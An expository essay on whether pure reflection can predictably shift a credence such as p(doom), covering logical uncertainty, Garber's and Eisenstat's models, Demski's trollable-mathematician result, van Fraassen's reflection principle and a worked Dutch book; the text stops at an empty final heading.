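# Can Thinking Alone Predictably Change a Forecast? Logical Uncertainty and the Probability of AI Catastrophe

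## The question and the concepts it needs

People change their probabilities because they learn something new about the world or because they think more about what they already know. Probability theory has a well-developed account of how new information should change a probability, but a much less developed one of how further thinking should. This is a problem for forecasts that rest mostly on arguments, such as those about what advanced artificial intelligence will do to humanity. The question is whether a forecaster can predict how further thinking will change her probability on average and, if so, whether she should make that change now.

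Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI at 10%. She plans to spend a week working through the steps of one argument for expecting that catastrophe, without reading anything or asking anyone. She thinks there is a 30% chance that the argument holds, which would raise her forecast to 24%, and a 70% chance that it fails, which would lower it to 4%. Her forecast is certain to change, but the average she expects is 0.3 × 24% + 0.7 × 4% = 10%, the same as her current forecast.

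If the argument's failure would instead lower her forecast only to 9%, with the other numbers unchanged, the average becomes 7.2 + 6.3 = 13.5%. Before the week begins, she then expects her forecast to end it 3.5 points higher than it is today.

A *credence* is a degree of belief, written as a number between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes a person who is 80% confident in a possibility as having a credence of 0.8 in it. A person's *p(doom)* is her credence that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. *Pure reflection* is thinking that changes a credence without any new observation of the outside world, and the forecaster does nothing else during her week. Her *expected shift* is the average of the credences she anticipates holding later, minus her current credence. It is zero in the example and 3.5 points in the variant.

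An *AI timeline* is a person's probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches some stated level. People usually quote only the median date, and the median can be expected to change even when the credences are not. Suppose someone gives 60% to 2030 and 40% to 2050, and an afternoon's thought will settle which it is. Her median today is 2030. By evening it will be 2030 with probability 60% and 2050 with probability 40%, so its expected value is 0.6 × 2030 + 0.4 × 2050 = 2038, eight years later than today's median. Her credence that AI will reach the level by 2035 is 60% now, and by evening it will be 100% with probability 60% and 0% otherwise, so its expected change is zero. An expected change in the median is therefore not in itself a sign of a fault, and a check for one should look at the credences instead.

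### Conservation of expected evidence

The standard theory requires the expected change in a credence from new evidence to be zero. Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) gave this rule the name that writers on AI risk use. It begins with Friedrich Spee, a priest who in 1631 described how courts reasoned about accused witches. The courts took a prisoner's fear as proof of guilt, but they also took a lack of fear as proof, on the grounds that witches put on a bold front. A judge who would become more confident of guilt either way had no reason to wait for the observation before raising his confidence.

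The result is older than the name. The LessWrong wiki entry, also titled *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, lists "law of total expectation" and "law of iterated expectations" as other names for it. *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result*, a post on the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles, cites Goldstein (1983).

To prove it, let H be any claim, and let E₁, E₂, … Eₙ be the possible results of an inquiry, exactly one of which will come about. Then:

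P(H) = Σᵢ P(H and Eᵢ)

P(H) = Σᵢ P(Eᵢ) P(H | Eᵢ)

The first line splits H into the separate ways it can be true, one for each result. The second line uses the definition of conditional probability, P(H | Eᵢ) = P(H and Eᵢ) / P(Eᵢ). If the reasoner will adopt P(H | Eᵢ) as her new credence on finding Eᵢ, then the sum is the average of her possible later credences, and it equals her current credence.

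A *martingale* is a sequence whose expected next value always equals its present value. If someone follows the rule at every step, their credences form a martingale.

In the variant, the forecaster gives the argument a 30% chance of holding, and expects her p(doom) to be 24% if it holds and 9% if it fails. Together these imply a current p(doom) of 13.5%, which contradicts the 10% she has stated. She could remove the contradiction by moving up to 13.5%. She could also keep the 10% and change one of the other numbers, by deciding that failure should take her to 4%, that success should take her only to about 12%, or that the argument's chance of holding is about 7%. The equation doesn't determine which number to change, so she has to decide which of the four she trusts least. Someone who foresees a shift therefore doesn't necessarily have to make it now.

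The proof is short because it assumes a lot. Its first assumption is that the forecaster's credences are *coherent*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, this means that the credences assigned to the possibilities under consideration are never negative and sum to 1, and that the credence in any claim is the sum of the credences in the possibilities where the claim is true. The forecaster in the variant doesn't meet these conditions, and the equation shows this.

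It also needs a fixed list of possibilities that are mutually exclusive (no two hold together) and jointly exhaustive (at least one holds). A week of thought may turn up possibilities that are not on the list. The forecaster could find that the argument neither holds nor fails, because a key word in it has two meanings, or she could think of a route to catastrophe that she had never considered. Philosophers call this *awareness growth*, which means coming to consider a possibility that one's earlier credences did not cover. Her 30% and 70% already add up to 100%, so she has no credence left for a new possibility.

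The remaining assumption is that she changes her mind by learning exactly one member of a known set of results and then *conditioning* on it. To condition, she sets the probability of every possibility incompatible with the result to zero and scales up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1. People who think for a week often change their minds in other ways, such as getting tired of a worry or losing track of a consideration that mattered to them on Monday. A more basic difficulty is that pure reflection may provide no E to condition on, unless we count "I have found that the argument holds" as an E. In *Rational Credence Through Reasoning*, Dogramaci (2018) endorses the philosopher Julia Staffel's point that much reasoning with degrees of belief involves no new evidence, so conditioning is irrelevant to it.

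### Not knowing what follows from what one knows

The forecaster spends the week trying to reduce a kind of uncertainty that the standard theory cannot represent. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it with a computer that has one input wire and one output wire. An onlooker who knows the program can still be unsure of the output for two reasons. The input may depend on a coin toss he did not see, or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is odd or even, which he has not worked out. With enough time, he can work out the answer about the digit by thinking alone, but he cannot learn how the coin fell that way.

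The coin is an example of *empirical* uncertainty. The digit is an example of *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about what follows from information one already has. Bloom and Demski also describe it as uncertainty about computations in *Logical Uncertainty*.

Most people would have a credence of one half that the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi is odd, though they do not think anyone drew the digit at random. Yuan (2016) points out in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* that it is one particular digit, and that mathematicians have not even proved that the ten digits appear equally often in the long run. He and his readers still put about one tenth on each value. This seems right, but a coherent reasoner cannot do it.

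To see why, suppose the 87,653rd digit is odd, and let D be the claim that it is. D is then a truth of arithmetic, so every claim implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. If A implies B, then B is true in every possibility where A is true, so a coherent reasoner has P(A) ≤ P(B). Therefore P(D) ≥ P(1 + 1 = 2) = 1. If the digit is even instead, the same argument gives credence 1 to the claim that it is even and 0 to D. Either way, a credence of one half breaks the rules of probability.

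In this sense, the standard theory assumes *logical omniscience*, the idealisation that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it believes. This assumption follows from coherence.

One also cannot simply assign the 50% and keep using ordinary logic. Bloom and Demski show this with a bet on whether a digit of pi is even or odd. One of those two claims is false; call it Q. A mathematical falsehood implies every statement, so Q implies that the bettor will win a billion dollars. If Q has a credence of one half, the bet seems worth half a billion dollars. Anyone who wants to keep the 50% must therefore restrict which implications a reasoner may use before she has checked them.

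Many philosophers reply that omniscience is an ideal that people can approach but never reach, like frictionless motion in physics. Dogramaci is unpersuaded. He finds a credence of 1/10 that the trillionth digit of pi is a 2 perfectly rational, and he sees no reason why even an ideally rational agent should be certain what the digit is. Knowing pi's expansion seems to him a matter of speed and memory, or of being well informed, and he does not count those as rationality. The statistician Leonard Savage observed that someone who must risk money on a remote digit would have to compute it to comply fully with the theory, even if the computing cost more than the prize. Hacking replied in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* that the problem applies to logical consequence in general, and that pi is only a convenient example.

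The forecaster's argument is another example. If "the argument holds" means that its conclusion follows from things she already accepts, then it either holds or does not, and a coherent reasoner would give it a credence of 1 or 0 from the start. The forecaster's 30% is therefore as incoherent as the 50% on the digit, and she does not satisfy the assumptions of the proof even in the original example, where the average is exactly 10%. A logically omniscient reasoner does satisfy them, but her expected shift from pure reflection is zero because she has nothing left to work out and reflection never changes her forecast. The usual proof of conservation of expected evidence therefore does not cover a person who changes her mind by thinking.

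The usual proof that someone's current probability must match the one she expects to hold later does not apply to such a person. The two can still match, and it may still be a fault in her when they do not. Garrabrant and colleagues developed *logical induction*, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims and refining them as proofs arrive, partly to supply another standard for reasoners like her.

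### What "predictable" can mean

Writers often mean different things when they discuss whether a rational person's credences can move predictably, and distinguishing these meanings resolves some of their disagreements.

In the variant, the shift is predictable because the forecaster's own probabilities imply a non-zero expected shift: the average of her possible later forecasts, weighted by how likely she thinks each is, differs from her current forecast. This is the only meaning of "predictable" discussed here that conservation of expected evidence forbids, and it is the one at issue when people ask whether thinking alone can predictably change a forecast.

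A shift can also have a likely direction while the expected shift is zero. In the original example, the forecaster gives 70% to ending the week lower than she began, but the likely fall is six points and the unlikely rise is fourteen, so the expected shift is zero. Demski (2019), in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence*, lists "you can't predict that you'll update in a particular direction" among the errors that people draw from the rule. His counterexample is a universal law that one already mostly believes. For example, suppose a scientist has 90% credence in the law, and her next experiment has an even chance of finding an exception if the law is false. She then has a 5% chance of dropping to zero and a 95% chance of rising to about 94.7%. She can be very confident that her credence will rise, but she has no reason to raise it today.

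The same pattern can occur in pure reflection. Yuan mentions that, before anyone has tried dividing a very large number N by anything, a reasonable credence that N is prime is about 1/ln N. For a number near 10¹⁰⁰, that is roughly 0.43%. Suppose someone then tests whether the number is divisible by 3. There is a one in three chance that it is, in which case her credence falls to zero. Otherwise it rises by half, to about 0.65%. Her credence will probably rise, but its expected value after the test is still 0.43%, even though she is far from omniscient and has observed nothing outside her own calculation.

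An expected shift of zero still limits the chance a forecaster can give to a large rise in her credence. If the forecaster at 10% gave more than a one-in-five chance to finishing the week at 50% or above, those outcomes alone would contribute more than 10 points to the average, and the other outcomes could not offset this because credences cannot be negative. In general, someone whose expected shift is zero can give at most a 1/k chance to holding at least k times her present credence at a stated later date. A person with a p(doom) of 1% who thinks it quite likely that a month's reflection would put her at 10% has therefore made a mistake somewhere. However, a forecaster can stay within this limit and still have a nonzero expected shift. The forecaster in the variant gives a 30% chance to reaching 24%, which is below the limit of almost 42%, but her expected shift is 3.5 points.

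Finally, a shift may be predictable only to an observer who has computed more. Suppose a colleague worked through the same argument last year and found that its fourth step fails. He knows that the forecaster, if she is careful, will end the week at 4%. He therefore expects her forecast to fall by six points, while she expects no change on average, and neither has made an error. *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* gives a numerical example with ordinary data. Two rival models start at 0.50 each. Credence in the true model rises to 0.60 on average over the data that model would produce. Someone who knows which model is true can therefore expect a rise of ten points, whereas someone who does not know must average over both possibilities and gets 0.50 again.

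It would be unreasonable to require everyone to be unpredictable to such an observer. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person finds acceptable one by one but that together guarantee her a loss, and being open to one is a traditional mark of irrational credences. Garrabrant and colleagues note, following the philosopher Ellery Eells, that under the traditional formulation a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against a customer just by knowing one logical fact that she does not. By that test, anyone unsure of a digit of pi is irrational. Still, how much more work the observer has done seems to matter. A colleague who needed a year of work to find the flaw has no grounds to criticize the forecaster, but if he found it in ten minutes, using nothing that she lacked, her 30% starts to look too high.

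These cases can be hard to tell apart from a record of past forecasts. If someone's p(doom) has risen slowly for two years, she may have expected the rise and failed to act on it. She may instead have known that small rises were likely and a large fall was possible, or she may have been gradually reaching a conclusion that others had already reached. The direction of the changes is consistent with all three, so one would need to know what she expected at the time.

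A real p(doom) is harder to assess than a credence about pi because it mixes logical and empirical uncertainty, as Garrabrant and colleagues say practical cases usually do. Whether an argument's conclusion follows from its premises is a logical question. How companies will train their systems in five years and whether a government will step in are empirical questions, which thinking alone can't settle. Computing the parity of a digit settles a person's credence at 0 or 1, but the forecaster is still at 24% or 4% when she finishes with her argument. Part of her remaining uncertainty is about the world, and part probably comes from other arguments she hasn't yet examined. She may have no good way to tell how large each part is.

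## Treating a proved theorem as a piece of evidence

The usual proof of conservation of expected evidence fails for the forecaster because it assumes she is coherent, and a coherent forecaster has nothing to learn by thinking. The most direct repair is to let her be unsure of logical facts and condition on each one when she proves it, as she would on an observation. "The argument holds" could then be one of the possible results E₁, E₂, … in the proof. This requires weakening coherence enough that she can give a logical fact a credence between 0 and 1, but not so much that the averaging equation stops applying to her. Philosophers and mathematicians have tried several ways of doing this, and only some restore an expected shift of zero.

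### Requiring coherence only where one has checked

The statistician I. J. Good made an early attempt in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950). He thought it natural, at least for betting, to give a probability of about 1/10 to the claim that the millionth digit of π is a 7, but he admitted that his axioms ruled this out. One axiom gave equivalent propositions equal probabilities, and so gave every truth of arithmetic a probability of 1. Good suggested a weaker axiom that requires equal probabilities only once a person has *seen* that the propositions are equivalent.

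Good called a body of beliefs reasonable if reasoning from it produces no contradiction. Under the weaker axiom, a contradiction shows only that the beliefs are "now unreasonable", and they may have been reasonable the day before. He had practical uses in mind, since chess players and applied mathematicians often save time by assuming a theorem merely because it is very likely. For example, mathematicians assume that the latest term of a convergent sequence is close to its limit because the last three terms are close together.

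Good's axiom permits the forecaster's 30%, but it doesn't specify how her other credences should change when she proves something. Garber raises this problem in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) for any theory on which a person who learns a logical fact simply restores coherence as best she can. Suppose she has a credence of 0.4 in a hypothesis h and 0.3 in "h and e", and then proves that h entails e. The two credences must now be equal. She can lower the first to 0.3, raise the second to 0.4, or raise both to 0.5. The same proof may therefore lower her credence in h, leave it unchanged, or raise it. If the theory doesn't determine which credence she will adopt after each possible discovery, it can't require the average of those credences to equal her current one.

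Hacking went further in 1967, as Skipper and Bjerring explain in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*. He called a claim *personally possible* for someone if she does not know that it is false. A personally entails B for her if "A and not B" is not personally possible, and only personal entailments constrain her credences. Hacking deliberately did not require her to know what follows from what she knows, even by *modus ponens*, the rule that leads from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". If she always knew the result of the next step, she would know the result of every later step and so be logically omniscient.

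Under Hacking's theory, a person can therefore count as rational even if she misses a one-step inference. Hacking hoped to still place some constraint on her beliefs by asking whether she would accept bets that guarantee a loss from a bookmaker who knows no more than she does. Ellery Eells objected that such a bookmaker would also miss any incoherence she had overlooked, so she would count as rational until she noticed it.

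In the variant, the forecaster is at 10% but gives a 30% chance to moving to 24% and a 70% chance to moving to 9%. Under Hacking's theory, she makes no mistake until she works out that the average is 13.5%. She then knows that her credences conflict and has to change one of them. Conservation of expected evidence is therefore restored only for shifts that a person has actually foreseen. This weak version of the rule still covers someone who foresees a change in her forecast and wonders whether to make it now.

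### Giving an entailment its own credence

Garber wanted a theory in which a person could condition on a logical discovery, to solve a puzzle about scientific evidence. In 1915 Einstein argued for his theory of gravitation by showing that it explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that a scientist who is already certain of evidence e cannot raise her credence in a theory h by conditioning on e, because P(h | e) = P(h) when P(e) = 1. Yet the orbit of Mercury seems to have made Einstein more confident in his theory.

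Garber answered that Einstein became more confident when he discovered that his theory entailed the anomaly. A logically omniscient physicist would have known about the entailment as soon as she thought of the theory, so the puzzle arises only because the standard account assumes omniscience. Garber also thought it absurd to treat ignorance of logic as irrational when ignorance of the world is not. In his view, someone who doesn't know the smallest prime above one million is no more irrational than someone who doesn't know how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

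Garber preferred to think of probability theory as a pocket calculator for one problem at a time, and his proposal depends on this view. Some Bayesians instead imagine a scientific robot that could express every hypothesis in one ideal language and would know all the logical relations between them. The user of Garber's calculator enters only the sentences she cares about, and it treats each one as an unanalysed whole. One of these sentences can be "h entails e", written h ⊢ e. The possible states of the world are then all the ways of marking the sentences true or false. Since h ⊢ e is false in some of these states, she can give it any credence and still be coherent.

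So far, nothing connects the sentence h ⊢ e with entailment. Garber therefore added a condition for any sentences A and B:

P(A and B and A ⊢ B) = P(A and A ⊢ B)

The condition gives no credence to states in which A and A ⊢ B are true but B is false. Garber proved that this does not bring omniscience back, even in a language with infinitely many sentences. At least one coherent assignment of credences meets the condition and gives every sentence of the form A ⊢ B a credence strictly between 0 and 1, except where A is a tautology and B a contradiction.

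This restores a zero expected shift. Let K be the sentence "my premises entail the argument's conclusion", and let D be the sentence that AI causes a catastrophe. In the original example, the forecaster has P(K) = 0.3, P(D | K) = 0.24 and P(D | not K) = 0.04. If she will learn whether K is true and condition on the answer, the usual proof applies, and her expected later forecast is 10%. The numbers in the variant are incoherent by both Garber's standard and the usual one, so she has to change one of them before she starts.

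The proof's assumptions about a fixed list of results and about conditioning still have to hold, and Garber's device makes the first easy to overlook. K is either true or false, but by Friday the forecaster may have found neither a proof of K nor a flaw in it, so the possible results of her week are "I found a proof", "I found a flaw" and "I found neither". If she finds a proof, she also learns slightly more than that K is true, because she learns that someone looking where she looked could prove it within a week. Conditioning on K alone is harmless if this extra information has no bearing on D, but the information can matter a great deal if someone chooses which proofs she sees.

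Skipper and Bjerring object that Garber replaces one idealisation with another, because his reasoner must still recognise every tautology built from her sentences with "and", "or" and "not". Thirty sentences allow more than a billion combinations of true and false, and nobody checks a complicated formula against all of them. They also think Garber is wrong to place the limitation in the reasoner's language. People fail to see what follows from their beliefs because they have limited time and ability, and they would still fail if they reasoned in a small language.

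Other critics have asked whether the device solves Glymour's puzzle. When e is already certain, Garber's condition holds automatically and doesn't determine whether learning h ⊢ e should raise or lower one's credence in h. Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson, and separately Jan Sprenger, proposed solutions that also cover theories that explain the old evidence without entailing it. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that these solutions are either unsound or under-motivated. Howson argues in *Putting on the Garber Style?* that no approach of this kind can solve the puzzle and that a classical Bayesian solution exists. These disputes concern how a scientist's credence in h should respond to a particular entailment. The averaging equation holds whichever way the credence moves, so it doesn't depend on whether Garber succeeded in explaining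 Einstein's confidence.

### Limiting the number of steps

Skipper and Bjerring show that we can't require a reasoner to draw just the obvious inferences without also requiring the rest. A long proof is a chain of obvious steps, so if her credences already respect every obvious step, they also respect the whole chain. Skipper and Bjerring therefore don't require her credences to respect any inference in advance, and instead describe which credences she could reach by thinking.

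In their model, she spreads her credence over a set of worlds, some of which are impossible. An impossible world is a list of sentences, which may be incomplete or contradictory. Her credence in a claim is the total weight of the worlds in which it is true, and a claim counts as true in an impossible world if it is on that world's list. Her ability is n, the number of times she can apply a rule of inference. When she reasons, she may add to each list sentences that follow from it in at most n steps, and the list keeps its weight.

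For example, suppose she gives weight 0.6 to a list containing only "A" and "if A then B", and weight 0.4 to a list containing only "not B". Her credence in B is zero, because neither list contains it. With one use of modus ponens she can add B to the first list, and her credence in B becomes 0.6. Skipper and Bjerring prove that, in general, if B follows from A in n steps, then someone who can take n steps and has credence x in A can reach a credence of at least x in B. She can also become certain of any tautology she can prove in n steps.

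In this model, the forecaster's expected shift still isn't always zero. Reasoning adds sentences to lists and never removes a list or changes its weight, so her credence in an ordinary claim (one that isn't about her own credences) can rise or stay the same but cannot fall. If she thinks there is any chance that a week's reasoning will change her credence in B, she must expect it to rise on average. The same is true of "not B", and both credences can rise until they add up to more than 1. She could not use this model to represent the 70% chance that her argument fails and her credence falls to 4%.

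Under the model, she can also keep a credence of zero in B even when she knows that one step of reasoning would raise it to 0.6. Francesco Berto and Mark Jago complained that the model describes what an agent *can* infer but not what she *should*. Skipper and Bjerring reply that a theory of limited reasoners probably shouldn't demand particular inferences, since someone who drew every inference she could would fill her mind with trivialities. They seem right about which inferences to draw, but a person who doesn't draw an inference may still need a sensible credence in its conclusion, and the model doesn't supply one.

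### Changing a credence with true proofs

Of these models, Garber's comes closest to what is needed, because it lets a person be unsure of logical facts and makes her expected shift zero. Abram Demski found that if such a person conditions on theorems as she sees them proved, someone else can control her credences by choosing which proofs to show her, without ever telling her anything false. He informally calls this result "all mathematicians are trollable".

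The simplest version, which Demski credits mainly to Garrabrant, makes four assumptions about the mathematician:

- A computer program could calculate her credences.
- Her credences are coherent as far as "and", "or" and "not" are concerned.
- She gives no theorem of arithmetic a credence of zero. Arithmetic here means Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers.
- When she sees a proof of a theorem, she conditions on the theorem.

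If her credence in a sentence x is strictly between 0 and 1, the troll can push it as close to 0 or 1 as he likes.

To lower it, he looks for a theorem t for which her probability P(t | x) is at most one half. Such a theorem always exists. Suppose instead that P(t | x) were above one half for every theorem t. It would then be below one half for every refutable sentence, because the negation of a refutable sentence is a theorem. A program could calculate P(s | x) for any sentence s and label s "provable" if the value was above one half and "refutable" otherwise. The program would always finish, and it would label every theorem and every refutable sentence correctly.

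No program can do this. For any such program, one can construct a sentence G of arithmetic that is provably equivalent to "the program files G under 'refutable'". If the program files G under "refutable", writing out its calculation step by step proves G, so G is in the wrong file. If the program files G under "provable", the same method refutes G, so G is again in the wrong file. There must therefore be a theorem t with P(t | x) ≤ ½. The troll can find one by calculating her credence in each theorem in order, although this may take him a very long time.

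He then shows her a proof of "x implies t". This is a theorem because t is one, and anything implies a truth. Before the proof, the odds she gives x are P(x) / P(not x). If x is false, "x implies t" is automatically true, so conditioning on it removes none of her credence in "not x". If x is true, "x implies t" is true only when t is as well, so she keeps only the part of her credence in x that goes with t. Her new odds are:

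P(x and t) / P(not x) ≤ ½ × P(x) / P(not x)

One correct proof has at least halved the odds she gives x. Her new credences still meet the conditions, so the troll can find another theorem and do it again. If she starts at 50%, ten such proofs bring her credence in x below 0.1%. He can also push her credence up by applying the same method to "not x", so that each proof at least doubles the odds of x. As long as her credence hasn't reached 0 or 1, he can change direction whenever he likes.

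A mathematician could have a similar experience without a troll. The axiom of choice is an assumption about infinite collections that most mathematicians accept. Together with other standard axioms, it implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, which says that one can divide a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls, each the same size as the original. Someone who finds that conclusion hard to believe may reasonably become less confident of the axiom when she learns of the proof. The troll relies on every sentence having an endless supply of consequences that a computable reasoner finds surprising.

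In Demski's main version, the mathematician conditions on a theorem being *provable*, and she is certain that whatever is provable is true. This blocks some of the troll's moves, but the troll can still add correct proofs to any stream of proofs she is receiving so that her credence in some sentence swings back and forth forever, coming arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1.

The troll can do this even with sentences that someone will later prove or refute, which makes the problem harder to dismiss than if it affected only sentences that nobody can ever settle. Ten proofs can raise the mathematician's confidence in a claim from 50% to 99.9% the day before she sees it refuted.

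### Why her expected shift is still zero

The mathematician obeys conservation of expected evidence at every step, even though the troll can predict exactly which way her credence will move.

Suppose she starts with a credence of 50% in x, and the troll has found a theorem t with P(t | x) = 0.4. Her credence in "x implies t" is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. If she learns that this implication is true, her credence in x falls to 0.2 / 0.7, or about 29%. If she learns that it is false, which she thinks is 30% likely, her credence in x rises to 100%, because the implication is false only when x is true and t is false. Her expected credence in x is 0.7 × 0.2/0.7 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.5, the same as her current credence.

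The average includes a 30% chance of an outcome that cannot occur, since t is a theorem and nobody will ever refute "x implies t". The troll knows this, but she doesn't. The expected shift is an average over her own probabilities for what she will learn, and the troll's choice of proofs need not match them. Like the colleague who had already found the flaw in the forecaster's argument, he knows more than she does, but he also decides what she looks at next.

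If x is false, all ten implications are automatically true, so at the start she gave slightly more than a 50% chance to their all being true. The ten proofs that take her from 50% to below 0.1% are therefore not very surprising. A rise back to 50% would surprise her much more. Her expected shift is zero, which limits the chance she can give to a large rise. From below 0.1%, she gives less than a 1-in-500 chance to being back at 50% after the next ten proofs.

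For the same reason, she assigns probability 0 to her credence in x swinging back and forth for ever. By a standard theorem, a martingale that stays between 0 and 1 converges with probability 1. But a patient troll can keep her credence swinging for ever. A zero expected shift doesn't protect her, because her probabilities for what she will see proved are wrong.

One diagnosis, which Demski heard from a colleague, is that the mathematician ignores where her information comes from. If a friend picks balls from a pit and they are all blue, one should conclude that most of the balls in the pit are blue if he picked at random, but much less if he was looking for blue ones. Similarly, a mathematician who knew the troll's habits would expect him to bring her surprising consequences of x whether or not x was true, so another one would hardly change her probability for x. She would have to condition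 on "he showed me a proof of this theorem" and have sensible probabilities for what he will show her. Demski had not found a good way to model this.

He was less worried about trolls than about mathematicians who mislead themselves. A person who works alone also has to choose which proof to look for next, and a bad order could shift her credences in the same way. A one-sided search for arguments about AI risk might similarly shift a forecaster's credences.

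She could also escape the troll by changing her mathematical credences in some way other than conditioning. But Demski points out that before she sees a proof, she would approve of responding to it by conditioning, so she would want to change any plan to respond differently. He hoped that some reasoner who conditions might still be safe from any troll with no more computing power than the reasoner has, although he thought this unlikely.

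### A prior that limits the swings

Sam Eisenstat found a way to keep conditioning and still limit what a troll can do. Demski describes it in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. Eisenstat's reasoner starts from a *prior*, the credences she holds before seeing any proofs. Her prior covers both what she will learn and the order in which she will learn it.

She begins with a probability distribution μ over single sentences, which gives every sentence some positive probability. She then imagines an endless sequence of true sentences, announced one at a time. Each is drawn at random from μ, and redrawn if it contradicts the earlier ones by the logic of "and", "or" and "not". Her credence in a sentence is the probability that it appears somewhere in the sequence. When she sees the seventh proof, she conditions on the seventh announced sentence being the theorem it proves. A program can calculate the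 resulting credences to any accuracy.

Suppose that neither x nor "not x" follows from the announcements so far by the logic of "and", "or" and "not". Her credence in x is then at least μ(x), because Nature announces x next with at least that probability. It is also at most 1 − μ(not x), because Nature announces "not x" next with probability at least μ(not x). If μ(x) is 2% and μ(not x) is 1%, no sequence of proofs can take her credence in x below 2% or above 99% until the announcements settle the question.

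The troll can still show her that x implies t. She then rules out the sequences in which nature announces both x and "not t", and her credence in x may fall. But in her model x could still be the next announcement, however many of its surprising consequences she has seen. In the earlier version, each proof at least halved the odds she gave x, and this could continue indefinitely.

Her credences also settle down. If nature never announces anything that decides x, the sentences that matter to her credence in x are mainly those likely to come up before x or "not x" does. Some finite set of sentences accounts for nearly all of this probability. That set has only finitely many combinations of true and false, so after some date the announcements will rule out no more of them, and further theorems can barely affect her credence in x. Demski notes that the limit depends only on which sentences nature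 eventually announces, not on their order. If nature eventually announces every theorem of arithmetic, the limit is fully coherent with arithmetic.

The reasoner has a probability for each sentence that could come next and conditions on the one that does, so her expected shift is zero. Eisenstat's prior therefore follows the averaging rule and also protects against unlimited trolling, which shows that the two are compatible for a reasoner whose credences a program can calculate.

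Most sentences get little protection. The values of μ add up to 1, so at most a hundred sentences can have a μ of 1% or more. For nearly every sentence, the permitted range is almost the whole interval from 0 to 1, so the troll may still be able to move its probability a long way. We can choose μ to protect the few claims we care about most, but this leaves less for everything else, including claims that seem just as important.

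Eisenstat's reasoner also never learns that she is dealing with a troll. After a thousand announcements that all counted against x, she still treats the next one as a random draw from μ. Someone who noticed the pattern would expect the next theorem to count against x too, and would discount it in advance. Garrabrant and colleagues' logical inductors resist trolling in another way, and do not change their credences simply by conditioning on proofs.

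She must also be wrong about what the announcements will settle. In her model, nature eventually announces either x or "not x" for every sentence x, so she is certain that every question will be settled. If nature announces only the theorems of arithmetic, some questions will stay open forever, because some sentences are neither provable nor refutable. Her credences still converge, but she calculates her expected shift from probabilities that don't describe the proofs she will actually see. Someone who knows which proofs are coming can still predict, within the limits set by μ, which way her credences will move.

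## Bets against an expected change of mind

The reasoners that Garber and Eisenstat describe change their credences by conditioning on proofs, so they need probabilities in advance for what they might see proved. Someone who sets aside a week to think seldom has those probabilities. She may still have a fair idea of where her credence will end up, and some philosophers have argued that this is enough to rule out a non-zero expected shift. Their argument uses bets on the later credence itself, so it applies whether she changes her mind because of an observation, a proof, or something she cannot name.

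### Deferring to a later self

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed the *reflection principle* in 1984, in a paper called "Belief and the Will". Let P₀ be a person's credences now and P₁ her credences at some later date. For any claim A, and any number r that she thinks P₁(A) might turn out to be, the principle requires:

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r

If the forecaster supposes only that she will be at 24% on Friday, her probability now, on that supposition, should also be 24%. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) describes someone who follows this reflection principle as treating her future self as an expert. Despite its name, the principle applies whether the future probability r results from thinking or from any other process.

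Averaging over the possible values of r gives a weaker rule:

P₀(A) = Σᵣ P₀(P₁(A) = r) × r

The right-hand side is her expected later credence, so under the rule her expected shift is zero. The statistician Michael Goldstein argued for this version in 1983. The philosopher Brian Skyrms later proved the full principle within a theory that doesn't require people to change their credences by conditioning. The equation resembles conservation of expected evidence, but it averages over later credences instead of over pieces of evidence, as the usual proof does.

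A person can satisfy the weaker rule and still break the full principle. Suppose a forecaster at 10% thinks she is equally likely to end the week at 20% or 0%, but knows that she overreacts to arguments. She now thinks that 15% would be about right if she ends at 20%, and 5% if she ends at 0%. The errors she expects cancel out, so her expected shift is zero even though she doesn't regard her later self as an expert.

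### How the bookmaker makes his profit

In the variant of the running example, the forecaster gives 10% today but expects to end the week at either 24% or 9%, with a probability-weighted average of 13.5%. A bookmaker can turn the difference between 10% and 13.5% into a certain profit by trading two things with her.

The bookmaker trades a ticket and a contract with her. The ticket pays $1 if AI causes a catastrophe, and at a credence of 10% she considers 10 cents a fair price for it. The contract pays her, on Friday, one cent for each percentage point of her credence that day. By her own probabilities, it is worth 0.3 × 24 + 0.7 × 9 = 13.5 cents. On Monday the bookmaker buys the ticket from her and sells her the contract. On Friday he pays out the contract and sells the ticket back to her at the price set by her new credence.

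| Bookmaker's cash, in cents | She ends at 24% | She ends at 9% |
|---|---|---|
| Monday: buys the ticket | −10 | −10 |
| Monday: sells the contract | +13.5 | +13.5 |
| Friday: pays out on the contract | −24 | −9 |
| Friday: sells the ticket back | +24 | +9 |
| Total | +3.5 | +3.5 |

He gains 3.5 cents whatever she concludes. Whether the catastrophe happens doesn't affect his gain, because she has the ticket back by Friday, so nobody has to collect a payout after human extinction. If she expected her credence to fall, he would make the opposite trades. In general, his profit on a $1 ticket equals the size of her expected shift.

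Every trade is fair by her credences when she makes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that a fair bet in this sense has an expected value of zero for the person who takes it. Together, though, the trades form a Dutch book. The bookmaker needs her to have an expected later credence, to trade at her credences on both days, and to tell him on Friday what her credence is, but he doesn't need to know why it changed.

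She might foresee the scheme and refuse to trade on Monday. Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher argued that this makes such bets ineffective, although Briggs finds a reply by Skyrms compelling. Refusing would save her 3.5 cents, but she would still price the ticket at 10 cents and the contract at 13.5 while knowing that on Friday she will value them equally.

### When the later self is wrong

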